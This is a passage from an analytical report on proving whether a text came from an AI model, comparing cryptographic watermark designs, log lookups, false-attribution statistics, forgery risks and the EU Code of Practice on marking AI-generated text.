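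VOW needs a lot of computation to generate text, because the provider has to evaluate the keyed function for each candidate token. Doing this for all 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary took almost 13 seconds per generated token when the model wrote 32 texts at once. Luan and colleagues instead have the software draw a token from the model's own probabilities and keep it if it is green. If it is red, the software keeps it 5% of the time and otherwise draws again. This takes about two draws per token and gives exactly the same distribution as evaluating the whole vocabulary.

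Even so, the time per token rose from 33 to 80 milliseconds when generating 32 texts at once, and from 25 to 31 for a single text. SynthID-Text added less than 1% in Google DeepMind's test. The extra work per token shouldn't grow with the model's size, so the relative slowdown would probably be smaller for a large commercial model, but nobody has measured it.

VOW also distorts the model's word choices, as other red-green schemes do. The Qwen model's score fell from 81.1% to 78.0% on a set of school maths problems and from 54.9% to 50.0% on programming tasks. A weaker setting recovered most of the programming loss and still detected 98.7% of 200-token texts.

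Anthropic and Google use versions of SynthID-Text, which VOW doesn't support. Adapting VOW looks possible, since SynthID-Text also scores each token using the key and the tokens before it. But the provider would have to build its watermark on a VOPRF from the start, so a blind test wouldn't work on text already in circulation.

The provider can estimate the letter's length from the number of pairs, and can see which account sent the request and when. The regulator could disguise the length by adding dummy pairs, but the current evidence format requires every recorded pair to come from the text, so the set-up record would first have to allow for padding.

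The provider can always refuse to answer. It can't read the letter, so it can't refuse only the embarrassing ones, but it can refuse someone it doesn't want to help. A refusal is at least visible, unlike a false "no".

The asker also learns the colour of every pair, and could use those colours to strip out the watermark or to build a text that passes the test. Because the queries are blinded, the provider cannot notice a suspicious series of related ones. VOW therefore suits vetted askers better than the general public.

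VOW usually fails to detect text that a language model has paraphrased. At a 1% false positive target, it detected fewer than 10% of the longer texts after paraphrasing. It still detected more than 85% of them when 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words were replaced with synonyms instead.

### Proving a test on a text that is already public

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) deals with the case where everyone can see the text and only the key needs protection. If a company tells a court that a text carries its watermark and the court asks for evidence, PVMark lets the company produce a zero-knowledge proof that it counted the green tokens correctly.

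The company first publishes a commitment to its key. To test a text, it proves that the committed key gives a certain number of green tokens. The text, the count and the rules are public, but the key stays hidden. Anyone can calculate the score from the count and compare it with the threshold.

The proof works equally well when the count is low, so a provider can use it to support a denial that the text came from its system, which a proof of inference cannot do. The commitment also stops the provider from disowning a harmful text by running the test with a different key.

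To make the proof practical, Duan and colleagues split the text into small batches and keep a running total of the green tokens. A technique called folding merges the checks for all the batches into one. Folding normally makes each intermediate total public, which would help an attacker work out which tokens are green. PVMark instead publishes a hash of each intermediate total combined with a secret number, and reveals only the final count.

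| Watermark | Preparing and proving, 200 tokens | Preparing and proving, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green | About 16 s | About 30 s |
| SynthID-Text | About 32 s | About 175 s |

Checking a PVMark proof takes less than two seconds. That is much longer than VOW's 62 milliseconds, but the difference hardly matters in a lawsuit. For a 200-token text with a red-green watermark, the proof occupies between 0.8 and 14 KB, depending on the proof system. Unlike VOW, PVMark works with SynthID-Text's tournament sampling. But the provider has to use a modified version of the watermark, because the usual random number generators and hash functions are inefficient or unsuitable for this kind of proof.

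With PVMark, the regulator would still have to show its letter to the provider. A different zero-knowledge proof could hide the text from the people who check the result, but the provider would still need the text to compute the proof. PVMark is useful once the letter is a court exhibit or has appeared in a newspaper, but not while the investigation must stay confidential.

### Watermarks that anyone can test

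VOW and PVMark both need the provider's cooperation for every test. A provider using a public-key watermark embeds it with a secret key and publishes a second key for detecting it. The regulator runs the test on its own computer, so the provider can't refuse and doesn't learn of the test.

This also removes the provider's control over who can run the test, so a manager could test every complaint he receives without leaving a record for an auditor.

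The most direct design hides a digital signature in the text, which anyone can check with the public key. One such system, PDW, needs about 1,000 tokens to carry the signature. Luan and colleagues found that it detected 97.4% of texts of that length but severely reduced the quality of the output. The model that solved 81% of the maths problems without a watermark solved 1.4% with PDW. Synonym replacement also defeated PDW, because the tester must recover the whole signature to verify it.

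UPV, another early design, trains one neural network to mark text and releases a second one to detect the mark. It works on short texts and takes about 8 milliseconds. But the two networks have no cryptographic link, and no setting guarantees a chosen false positive rate. At its default threshold, UPV flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts, nearly 300 times as many as VOW. Duan and colleagues add that an attacker might use the public network to train a copy of the private one.

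### DHMark's votes

In *DHMARK*, Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the fragility of a hidden signature. The provider signs a 32-bit identifier and places it in a public registry. The text carries only statistical evidence for that identifier, so the tester doesn't have to recover a long message.

The software turns the 32 bits into 96 yes-or-no questions, such as whether bits 3, 8 and 20 add up to an odd number. Each possible next token, combined with the four tokens before it, gives an answer, 0 or 1, to one of the questions. If "overdue" gives a right answer and "late" a wrong one, the software chooses "overdue". If no suitable token gives a right answer, it writes an ordinary one. In a 2,000-token text, each question gets about 21 answers. The tester takes the majority answer to each question and compares the results with the identifiers in the registry.

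Fu and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 30 prompts per setting. At 2,000 tokens, the detector accepted every unedited text and 96.7% to 100% of texts after each of eight kinds of edit, such as deleting a tenth of the tokens or cutting out a quarter of the text. At 500 tokens, it accepted every unedited text but only 80% of texts after random deletions. They didn't test paraphrasing, measure text quality, or test any text as short as the regulator's letter, in which each equation would get about three votes.

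The false positive results are hard to interpret. An unmarked text should agree with about half the equations by chance, and the detector accepts any text that agrees with at least half. It should wrongly accept roughly one unmarked text in two. Fu and colleagues report that it accepted none of 90 control texts, even when they lowered the threshold to 30%, which almost any text should pass. The detector's other published requirements don't explain the rejections, because the control texts met them easily on average. The prototype may have calculated its score differently from the published formula. Even taken at face value, zero errors in 90 texts can't rule out a false positive rate of 3%.

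A more basic gap is that the prototype has only a placeholder for the step in which a tester works out a token's vote from the public key. Building that step would also help forgers, who could run the published procedure on every word before writing it. The procedure finds a vote by trying all 192 possibilities (96 equations with two answers each). Fu and colleagues accept that public votes would let others imitate the watermark for an identifier already in the registry. They guarantee only that nobody can add a new identifier without the provider's signing key.

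The regulator would also need to know the text's "public context", which in the published design includes the prompt, and somebody who holds only a letter doesn't have the prompt. The provider could use a broader context, such as one per model per day. A provider that instead registered an identifier for every response would, at a billion responses a day, use up all 4.3 billion 32-bit identifiers in less than five days.

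### Signatures that survive editing

Watermark designers usually promise that an innocent person's text will rarely test positive. This promise, called soundness, assumes that the writer has had no contact with the key or with marked text. It does not cover a fraudster who asks the model for a thousand letters, studies them and then writes a different one designed to test positive.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines a stronger property, unforgeability. An attacker who has the public testing key and requests as many marked texts as he can must still be unable to produce a text that tests positive, unless it is close to one he received from the model. "Close" has to allow for some editing, because the watermark would be useless on real documents if every changed comma counted as a forgery.

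Their construction divides the model's output into blocks of equal length:

1. The model writes the first block normally.
2. The software computes a special hash of that block, from which a tester can later tell whether another text is close to it. It signs this hash.
3. It hides the hash and signature in the word choices of the second block, then signs the second block and hides that signature in the third, and so on.
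4. A tester extracts the signature from one block and checks that the block before it is close to what the provider signed.

The last block contains a signature, but there is no later block that can be used to verify it. A positive result on two blocks therefore guarantees only that the first is close to something the model wrote.

How much editing the watermark tolerates depends on who can test it. Lin and colleagues prove that if the testing key stays secret, the watermark survives the replacement of a fixed share of each block, however long the blocks are. In the public-key version, the share it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer, and the opening part of each block must be intact. Both versions cover only substitutions, because an inserted word shifts everything after it within the block. Lin and colleagues expect that signatures tolerating insertions and deletions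 are achievable.

The text must be at least two full blocks long, and the model must have had enough freedom in choosing the words. The proofs don't give a block length in tokens, but PDW needs about 1,000 tokens to carry one ordinary signature, which suggests that a 300-token letter would be much too short. Lin and colleagues prove theorems but don't present a working system or measure speed, text quality or detection.

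Their watermark also lets the tester recover the model's original wording from an edited copy, because the special hash records enough information to find the differences between two close texts. A regulator could see that the fraudster had changed only the account number, without anyone keeping a log. But suppose a patient asks a model for help with a letter about her illness, replaces her name with an invented one and posts the letter online. If the testing key is public, any reader might be able to restore her name.

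### Publishing half of the key

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) write in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly testable at once. They ask how much harm a provider would do by publishing a detector for an ordinary statistical watermark.

They tried to remove a two-key watermark from texts of about 360 tokens, assuming the provider had published both keys. The table shows how often they succeeded with different kinds of feedback from the detector.

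| What the detector reveals | After replacing up to 10% of words | After rephrasing the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 82.0% |
| Yes or no | 8.4% | 92.9% |
| A score for each token | 97.8% | 99.5% |

A yes-or-no detector gives little help to someone trying to remove a watermark with a few edits, and rephrasing the text usually removes it without any detector. Scores for individual tokens are far more dangerous, and VOW reveals this kind of information when it gives token colours to the person running the test.

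Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the software writes each token with one of two keys, chosen at random, and the provider publishes only one of them. Anyone can test for the public half of the watermark, while the provider can test for both halves. The two halves should be about equally strong in an unedited text. Someone who uses the public detector to edit a text mainly changes the public half, and the provider can test for the resulting imbalance.

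The public test lets a newsroom run a first check without showing its text to anyone, but it uses only part of the evidence, so it needs a longer text for the same certainty. To confirm the result with both halves of the key, the newsroom would have to submit the text and trust the provider again, unless the provider also offered a blind test. The method's protection comes from keeping half the key secret, and Milis and colleagues do not claim that the watermark is unforgeable.

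### The designs compared

The first row describes the ordinary detectors that providers run today. Nobody appears to have put any of the other tests into service.

| Design | Who sees the text | Who can check the result | Text needed | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own detector | Provider | Nobody outside | About 80% detected at 200 tokens (OpenAI, 1% false positive target) | Very low | In use |
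| VOW | Asker, and any reviewer it chooses | Asker, then any reviewer with the text and transcript | 99.4% detected at 200 tokens | 62 ms per 500-token test; slower text generation | Measured prototype |
| PVMark | Provider and everyone who checks | Anyone | Same as the underlying watermark | 30 to 175 s to prove 2,000 tokens; under 2 s to check | Measured prototype |
| PDW | Asker only | Anyone with the text | 97.4% detected at 1,000 tokens | 0.6 s per 500-token test; severe loss of quality | Measured prototype |
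| UPV | Asker only | Anyone can rerun the network | Works on short texts | 8 ms per 500-token test; very slow text generation | Measured prototype |
| DHMark | Asker only | Anyone with the text, context and registry | 500 to 3,000 tokens tested | About three draws per token when writing | Partial prototype; public-key step missing |
| Robust signatures | Asker only (public-key version) | Anyone with the text | At least two full blocks, length not specified | Not measured | Theory |
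| Half-public key | Asker only for the public test; provider for the full one | Anyone for the public half | About 360 tokens tested | Not given | Measured prototype |

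## Estimating and preventing false attribution

A test can run as designed and still lead the regulator to accuse the wrong person. The test may wrongly attribute a letter to the AI system by chance. The regulator may misread a correct result, for example by mistaking a translation for original text, or someone may have forged the evidence. Tightening the threshold mainly reduces chance errors, so misreading and forgery need other safeguards.

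### False accusations in a million letters

Suppose the regulator tests a million letters, 1,000 of which came from the model. The test correctly flags 994 of them at the 99.4% detection rate that Luan and colleagues measured for VOW on 200-token texts. The table shows how many of the other 999,000 it wrongly flags at different false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Innocent letters flagged | Share of flagged letters that are innocent |
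|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 91% |

The result depends just as much on how common the model's letters are. If only 10 of the million came from the model, even the strictest setting would flag about as many innocent letters as guilty ones. The general rule is

odds after a positive = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

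At the strictest setting, a positive result multiplies the odds that a letter came from the AI system by 99,400. If the regulator has good reason to suspect a letter and puts those odds at even before the test, a positive leaves about one chance in 100,000 that the letter came from elsewhere. The same result is much weaker evidence against a letter that nobody had reason to suspect. This matters because the final EU Code of Practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), provides for free, unlimited detection requests by regulators, newsrooms and schools. A school could therefore run every essay through a detector, including those of students it has no reason to doubt.

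These calculations also assume that the stated false positive rate is right. VOW's six errors in a million texts are consistent with a true rate of 2 to 14 in a million. A provider that tested 1,000 human-written letters and found no errors couldn't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false accusations in the example. To support a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have to test about 300,000 letters without an error.

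Good results at a loose setting don't guarantee good results at a strict one. SelfHash, the older detector, flagged fewer texts than expected at the 1% setting but made far too many errors at 1 in 100,000.

Repeated phrases are one reason watermark detectors wrongly flag human-written text. *ByteMark* (2026) tested a detector on human-written text in several languages, using a threshold that should have flagged 2.28% of passages. When the detector counted every repetition as new evidence, it flagged 5.1% of the Chinese passages and 4.0% of the German ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that counting each repeated phrase only once brought the error rate back in line with the theory. Desyatirikov notes that outsiders can't calculate the rate for Claude's watermark because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it handles repeated passages or how many keys it uses.

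SynthID-Text offers a detector that learns from examples instead of using a fixed formula. *TextSeal* avoids this kind of detector because it can't guarantee a false positive rate. *TextSeal* describes that guarantee as essential when an error could mean a wrongful accusation.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a version of SynthID from MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, and measured a false positive rate of 5.4% and a detection rate of 20%. At those rates, the detector in the example would flag about 54,000 letters wrongly and 200 correctly. These figures reflect a poor set-up and don't describe the detector that Google runs, but a court could easily receive evidence from a toolkit like this one.

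### More comparisons, more coincidences

If each comparison has a chance e of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in n independent comparisons is

1 − (1 − e)^n

*Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) applies this formula to physical evidence. To decide whether a tool cut a wire, an examiner slides the wire along a test cut until the scratches line up. Even a simple case involves at least 15 separate comparisons, so an error rate of 0.7% per comparison becomes about 10% for the whole examination. The paper also cites Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly accused after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. One root cause was the size of the fingerprint database, which made it possible to find an unusually close match from the wrong person.

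With watermarks, the number of comparisons grows with the number of keys. If the regulator asks ten providers about a letter that none of their systems generated, and each detector has a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one positive is 9.6%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Such searches may become routine, since the Code commits signatories to making their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and one of its options is to send a query to several companies' detectors.

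If a provider gave each of a million customers a separate key, an unwatermarked letter would almost certainly match at least one key, even with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 per key. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes using some of the tokens for a shared watermark, which shows whether the text is marked at all, and the rest to identify the key. The error limit for the shared watermark then doesn't depend on the number of keys.

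A log lookup involves far more comparisons. Suppose an innocent letter has a one-in-10^12 chance of being a near match for any given record. Over the provider's 3 × 10^10 records, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3%

In the million-letter example, this would produce about 29,500 false accusations. On a test database of 15 million records, the same threshold would wrongly match only about one letter in 67,000, so a small trial would look reassuring. Krishna and colleagues set their threshold to give a 1% error rate on 15 million records. By the same arithmetic, each innocent letter would match about 20 records in the full logs by chance at that threshold. The provider should therefore measure errors on its full log. Searching a single week would reduce the share of letters falsely accused from 3% to about 0.7%, if the regulator knows which week to search.

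### Why boilerplate and quotations break the formula

The formula assumes that every record has the same small chance of matching and that records match independently of one another. These assumptions fail for business letters. If a debt-collection agency generates 10,000 reminders from one template, a letter that a person writes from the same template may match all 10,000 or none.

An average error rate of 3% can hide large differences between letters. For example, 3% of the letters the AI system didn't write might use standard wording and almost always match, while the other 97% almost never do. Someone who sends standard letters would then be falsely accused nearly every time. Quotations have the same effect, since a letter that quotes a section of tenancy law may match every record that quotes the same section.

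Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic about large databases. They argue that texts become less likely to resemble one another as they get longer, and that a single stored output will rarely cover everything in a human-written text on a popular topic. Their argument is plausible for freely written essays but less so for forms and standard letters.

The provider can measure the error rate separately for each kind of letter. Letters that the regulator received before chatbots existed would make a good test set, because nobody could have used the model to write them. Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners always report how many database items they searched, how many results came back and how many they compared by hand. A provider's answer to the regulator should include the same figures.

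### Misreading a correct result

A log match shows that a model output certain words, not who wrote them first or who published them. Suppose a woman receives the fraudster's letter, pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether it is a scam. The model repeats the letter as it explains the warning signs. The provider's logs now contain the letter as output, so a search for it would match the account of the woman the fraudster was trying to deceive.

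A watermark can also come from proofreading or translation. Anthropic lists summarising and file conversion as other sources, and notes that people may later excerpt marked text or combine it with other writing.

Sometimes the model did compose the text, but the person who sent it never used the model. For example, a tenants' group might ask a model for a sample complaint and post the result on its website. Hundreds of tenants might then copy it, add their own names and send it to their landlords. Each letter could match the logs and test positive for the watermark, but a landlord who accused these tenants of using AI would be wrong.

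### Planted records and forged watermarks

Anyone with an account can plant a record in the logs by having the model repeat a text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* gives the example of a teacher who has the model repeat a student's essay and then accuses the student of plagiarism. In the study's experiments, this forgery fooled the log-based detector every time, even when the database was private. According to the study, it is also easier than forging a watermark.

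A forger can also learn to imitate a watermark from samples. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich tested this in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (2024). They counted a forgery as successful if it was well written and a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 identified it as watermarked. More than 80% of attempts succeeded against earlier red-green schemes, but only 4% did against SynthID-Text. With three times as many samples, the success rate against SynthID-Text rose to 15%.

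Jovanović and colleagues didn't adapt their method to SynthID-Text, so a forger who did might do better. But a separate test could identify the forgeries from statistical clues in the text. SynthID-Text's trained detector also reduced the forgeries' success rate from 15% to 5%, although it has a weaker guarantee against chance errors than the other detector.

Feedback from a detector helps forgers even more. Luan and colleagues forged text without the watermark key that passed all three red-green detectors they examined, including their own. Two of the detectors accepted every forged text, and the third accepted about 90%. VOW's proof can't expose such a forgery, because it shows only that the provider applied the right key to the text. The promised false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 covers only texts that someone wrote or selected without using the key or the detector.

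Another kind of forgery starts with genuine output. If a model writes a polite letter and someone inserts a threat, the watermark may survive. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* describes Cocktail, a system that puts two watermarks in the same text, one that tolerates edits and one that breaks when someone changes the words. If only the edit-tolerant watermark remains, the text probably came from the model but someone has since altered it. Under the Code, signatories measure whether their systems can recognise this kind of tampering.

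### Checking dates

Dates can expose many planted records. The teacher can plant the essay only after the student hands it in, so the log record will be later than the submission. The record from the woman who asked about the scam will likewise be later than the scam message. The provider should tell the regulator whether its earliest matching record predates the text's first known appearance, but it doesn't have to reveal the exact time. The daily commitments described earlier prevent the provider from secretly adding a record to a past day.

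The 30-day retention period limits this check. If a letter was first published 40 days ago, every remaining record dates from after its publication, so a match is almost no evidence of where the letter came from. A record from before publication isn't conclusive either. The author may have had the model correct her draft a week before she published it, or a forger may have obtained the draft and given it to the model.

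### Separating the user's words from the model's

Storing prompts as well as outputs would help the provider recognise proofreading and quotation. But the Code says any logging must be limited to output, and that it creates no general commitment to retain prompts.

The provider could instead make the comparison while the model is answering, before the provider discards the prompt. It could store one extra bit with each fingerprint to show whether those eight words had already appeared in the conversation. For the 6 × 10^11 fingerprints in the example, this would take only 75 GB. If the bit were set for 17 of the letter's 20 fingerprints, the regulator would know that most of the wording probably came from the user.

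Nobody appears to have tested this method. It would miss translations, because none of the translated words appear in the prompt, and a forger could evade it by disguising the text he wanted the model to repeat. It would also miss passages the model had memorised. For those, Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data, since a text that appears in both the training data and the logged outputs is probably memorised.

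### Requiring two independent tests

A log lookup can wrongly flag a letter because its wording is similar to logged text, while a watermark test can wrongly flag one because it happens to match the secret key. If these errors are independent, the chance that both tests flag an innocent letter in the example is 3% × 1/100,000, so the regulator could expect about 3 false accusations per 10 million innocent letters.

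Watermark detection and log search are also vulnerable to different kinds of forgery. A text that the model only repeated carries little or no watermark, and a text that a forger assembled outside the model won't be in the logs unless he plants it there too. Krishna and colleagues point out that the provider can easily use both methods together.

But both tests may wrongly flag the same letter, for example if it was translated or copied from the tenants' sample complaint. Requiring two positives also misses some letters that the model did write. If each test finds 80% of the model's letters and their failures are unrelated, both will flag only 64% of them.

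### Restricting access and letting people contest the result

Restricting access to the detector keeps forgers from learning from its answers. The Code lets providers limit detectors for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need until more reliable methods become available. It also encourages rate limits, but it entitles many of these experts to unlimited requests, so providers have to rely mostly on checking who they are. Access controls also don't stop forgers who work from samples.

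When access to the test is restricted, the accused may not qualify to run it. A student whose school has a positive result may have no way to check whether the school tested her whole essay or one paragraph. The signed detection result described earlier would help, because she could hash her essay and compare it with the hash in the result. With VOW, her own expert could rebuild the entire test from the school's record.

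*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York court decision, shows what can go wrong without a fair appeal. A professor accused a first-year student of using AI after Turnitin, a commercial detector, gave his essay an AI score of 100%. The student denied it and submitted results from two other detectors that gave a 0% chance of AI writing. The university's integrity officer upheld the accusation without considering those results, then also decided the student's appeal. The professor had emailed the student to encourage him to contest the finding.

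The court annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record. It didn't decide which detector was right. Its reasons included the professor's email, the university's failure to consider the student's evidence or let him have an adviser, and an appeal process that made the right to appeal meaningless.

British universities have faced similar complaints. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an international student who said they had used Google only to find synonyms. The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. It found the complaint only partly justified, because the university had reasonably concluded that the student had also colluded with someone.

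These cases involved detectors that judge writing style, which are less reliable than a well-calibrated watermark test. But people also need a fair way to appeal log lookups and watermark results, because a person may be able to explain a correct match. For example, earlier drafts could show that she wrote a letter herself before asking the model to translate it. To challenge the result properly, she also needs to know the false positive rate for that kind of text and how many records or keys the provider searched.

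### What a negative result means

A negative result says that the test didn't find enough evidence. How much it should reassure the regulator depends on how often the test detects text that really came from the model:

odds after a negative = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

The table shows the effect when the regulator starts with even odds. The SynthID-Text figures come from *Watermarks Without Verification*, which tested the distortion-free version on two open models.

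| Test and text | Detection rate | Chance that the text came from the model, after a negative |
|---|---|---|
| VOW, 200 unedited tokens | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| SynthID-Text, 400 unedited tokens | 56% to 59% | About 30% |
| SynthID-Text, 200 unedited tokens | 39% | 38% |
| VOW, longer texts after paraphrasing | Under 10% | At least 48% |

A negative result from VOW would nearly rule out the provider's model as the source of a letter, if the regulator could be sure that the provider had watermarked the model's output and that nobody had edited the letter. After paraphrasing, a negative result is almost no evidence. Code may contain no watermark to detect. *Watermarks Without Verification* found that 25% to 31% of code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

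SynthID-Text is also easier to remove than the earlier schemes that Jovanović and colleagues tested. An ordinary paraphrasing tool removed it in more than 90% of their attempts. They attribute this mainly to the length of its four-token window, which also makes the watermark harder to forge. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* similarly reports that 58 of 59 detected texts lost their SynthID watermark after one paraphrase.

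The gaps described earlier, such as expired records, unmarked output and other companies' models, further weaken a negative result. Even if the regulator could rule out every AI system, it wouldn't know which person wrote the letter.

*Watermarking* (2026) proposes setting separate limits for false attribution and false exclusion, which means wrongly ruling the model out. The auditor compares the text's score with the scores of known unmarked texts, and separately with those of known marked texts. For the first comparison, the usual calculation is

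p = (1 + number of unmarked texts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked texts)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked letters score at least as high as the suspicious one, p is 5 in 10,000. The auditor can exclude the model only if the suspicious letter's score would be unusually low for a marked text. If neither comparison is decisive, the verdict is inconclusive. A p of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 reference texts. The reference texts must also resemble the suspicious letter. If the marked examples include heavily paraphrased letters, many will score no higher than ordinary human writing, so the auditor will rarely be able to exclude the model.

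Inconclusive verdicts can make a test much less useful. The SynthID configuration in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* returned "uncertain" 80% of the time, which the study calls a "forensic dead zone". But an uncertain verdict is safer than a "no" that a court might take as proof of human authorship. A newsroom that tests a leaked memo with Anthropic's detector and gets a negative result can report that the detector found no Claude watermark, but not that a person wrote the memo.

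## Choosing a method for an oversight body

An oversight body should choose a method according to what it has to decide. A regulator with one suspicious letter wants to know whether a model wrote it. The police may want to identify the account that was used to produce it. A researcher may want to know what share of 2,000 letters came from a model, and an enforcement authority may want to check the provider itself.

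A watermark test is the best first test for a single text because it doesn't use other users' conversations and the largest providers already run one. A log lookup is a useful second test if the text is recent, and it can also find text whose wording is too constrained to carry a watermark.

Counting AI-written texts can use a much weaker signal than judging any individual text. To check a provider, the authority needs evidence that the provider can't alter later, such as daily commitments to its log or a zero-knowledge proof of a watermark test. It can also open ordinary accounts, generate a few hundred letters and see how many the provider's detector recognises.

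### Why finding an account should take a court order

According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, so an investigator who wants a name has to get it from the provider's logs. It would be a mistake for a provider to build a lookup service that returned the account with every match, even if only vetted officials could use it.

The account may belong to someone who didn't use the model to write the text, such as a woman who pasted a fraudster's letter into a chatbot to ask whether it was a scam. Or it may belong to someone who did but has good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who used a model to write a complaint about her employer. Vetting confirms who is asking, but not whether the request is justified.

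Private search makes the problem worse because a provider that can't see the letter can't object that it is a newspaper's leaked memo rather than a fraud. Someone independent has to read the text and the reasons for the request before anyone releases a name. A judge can do that and also hear from the provider and, where secrecy isn't essential, from the user.

### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, and the Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. The European Commission explains that signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. Anthropic says the Code has around 190 signatories.

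The final Code, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, uses "will" for measures that signatories must follow and "may" or "encouraged" for optional ones. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). That requirement covers the regulator's letter but not a fraudulent text message.

Signatories will also provide a detector. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations can use it for free, as often as they like. So can trusted flaggers, which are organisations that EU countries approve to report illegal content online. Courts aren't on the list, so a judge would probably have to ask an expert or the police to run the test.

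Several other rules would help the regulator:

- The provider must delete a submitted text immediately after testing it, although it may keep minimal data such as traffic logs for security.
- A new detector must still recognise text that the provider marked earlier.
- A provider that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities that enforce the Act.
- Those authorities can also demand the provider's compliance documents and access to its marking and detection systems, if they give reasons.

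The Code is weaker on error rates, which providers must measure on texts of different lengths and kinds, because it sets no maximum rate. The first draft, by Bontcheva and colleagues, would have required detectors to give a confidence score with each result, but the final measure on presenting results does not. The regulator should therefore ask for the false positive rate on letters like its own.

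Providers may also offer a detector that works without a watermark, but according to the Code, such detectors aren't mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that OpenAI shelved one in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose among several approaches, which differ in how much they expose:

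- A standard access method would let one program send the letter to several companies' detectors. This is convenient, but every company that receives the letter can read it.
- A publicly readable signpost in the text would show which company's detector to use. The regulator would then send the letter to only one company, but an employer could read the signpost too, without applying for access to any detector.
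- A group of providers could run a shared detector. Only one organisation would need to receive the letter, but it would handle inquiries about all of the providers.

The Code also accepts any other solution that works about as well. For a confidential investigation, the signpost is the best of these for the regulator but the worst for people who want to keep their AI use private. A second mark may also be hard to fit into a short letter.

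### How logging became optional

The first draft, from December 2025, came close to requiring logging. Under it, where watermarks and metadata have deficiencies, signatories "will establish and maintain" fingerprints of their output or logs for checking whether a text came from their system. The draft suggested logging for text in particular, and defined it as recording and indexing content verbatim. Since text watermarks have obvious deficiencies, many providers might have had to keep a searchable archive of everything their models wrote.

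By March 2026, the European Commission's (2026) second draft had changed "will" to "may" and called logging an "optional supplementary measure". It also limited any such log to output and excluded prompts. Freshfields lists the move from logging "where necessary" to optional logging among the notable changes in the final Code.

The final version kept that limit and added that fingerprinting or logging alone isn't enough to meet the Act's requirements, so a provider can't skip the watermark by promising to search its logs. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes logging as an optional third method, after metadata and watermarks. Logging would be the second method for free-form text, which can't carry metadata.

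A provider that keeps such a log must let users control what it records, who can access it and how long it lasts. The provider must also protect journalists' sources and delete the output as soon as the log has served its purpose. These protections are sensible, but a fraudster could use the controls to keep his letter out of the log. An oversight body therefore shouldn't plan on a complete archive of AI output, even from companies that have signed the Code.

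### Who can use a detector now

The Digital Omnibus amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rules. That deadline has passed, but letters written before it may have no watermark.

Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access through an online form. Selected businesses can also use it if they need to check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

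OpenAI announced in October that it would give researchers access to its detector first. The Code lists regulators and newsrooms alongside researchers, so they also have grounds to ask for access. A regulator should apply to each provider before an urgent case arises, because approval may take longer than the provider keeps its logs.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, the same week as the EU rules. The Act requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool, but only for images, video and audio. A Californian regulator that suspects an AI wrote a letter can still ask Anthropic to test it, since Claude's watermark applies worldwide, but state law does not require Anthropic to answer.

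### Counting AI letters without judging each one

Suppose a regulator has collected 2,000 debt-collection letters and wants to know how many came from a model. It could run an ordinary watermark test on each letter and correct the total for the test's known errors. But this would also produce a verdict on every sender, which the regulator doesn't need.

Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed a watermark that reveals the total but very little about any single letter. Their red-green-sequence watermark gives one colour to the whole response instead of one to each token:

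1. The model writes a complete response.
2. The software hashes the response with a secret key. The result makes it green or red, with equal probability.
3. If the response is green, the software sends it to the user.
4. If it is red, the software sends it with probability e^(−ε). Otherwise the model writes a new response and the process repeats, up to a limit of 20 in the experiments.

As before, ε is the differential privacy level. At ε = 1, the software sends 37% of the red responses it draws, so about 73% of the responses users receive are green. At ε = 2, it sends 14% of the red responses, so about 88% of the responses users receive are green. Text from other sources is green half the time.

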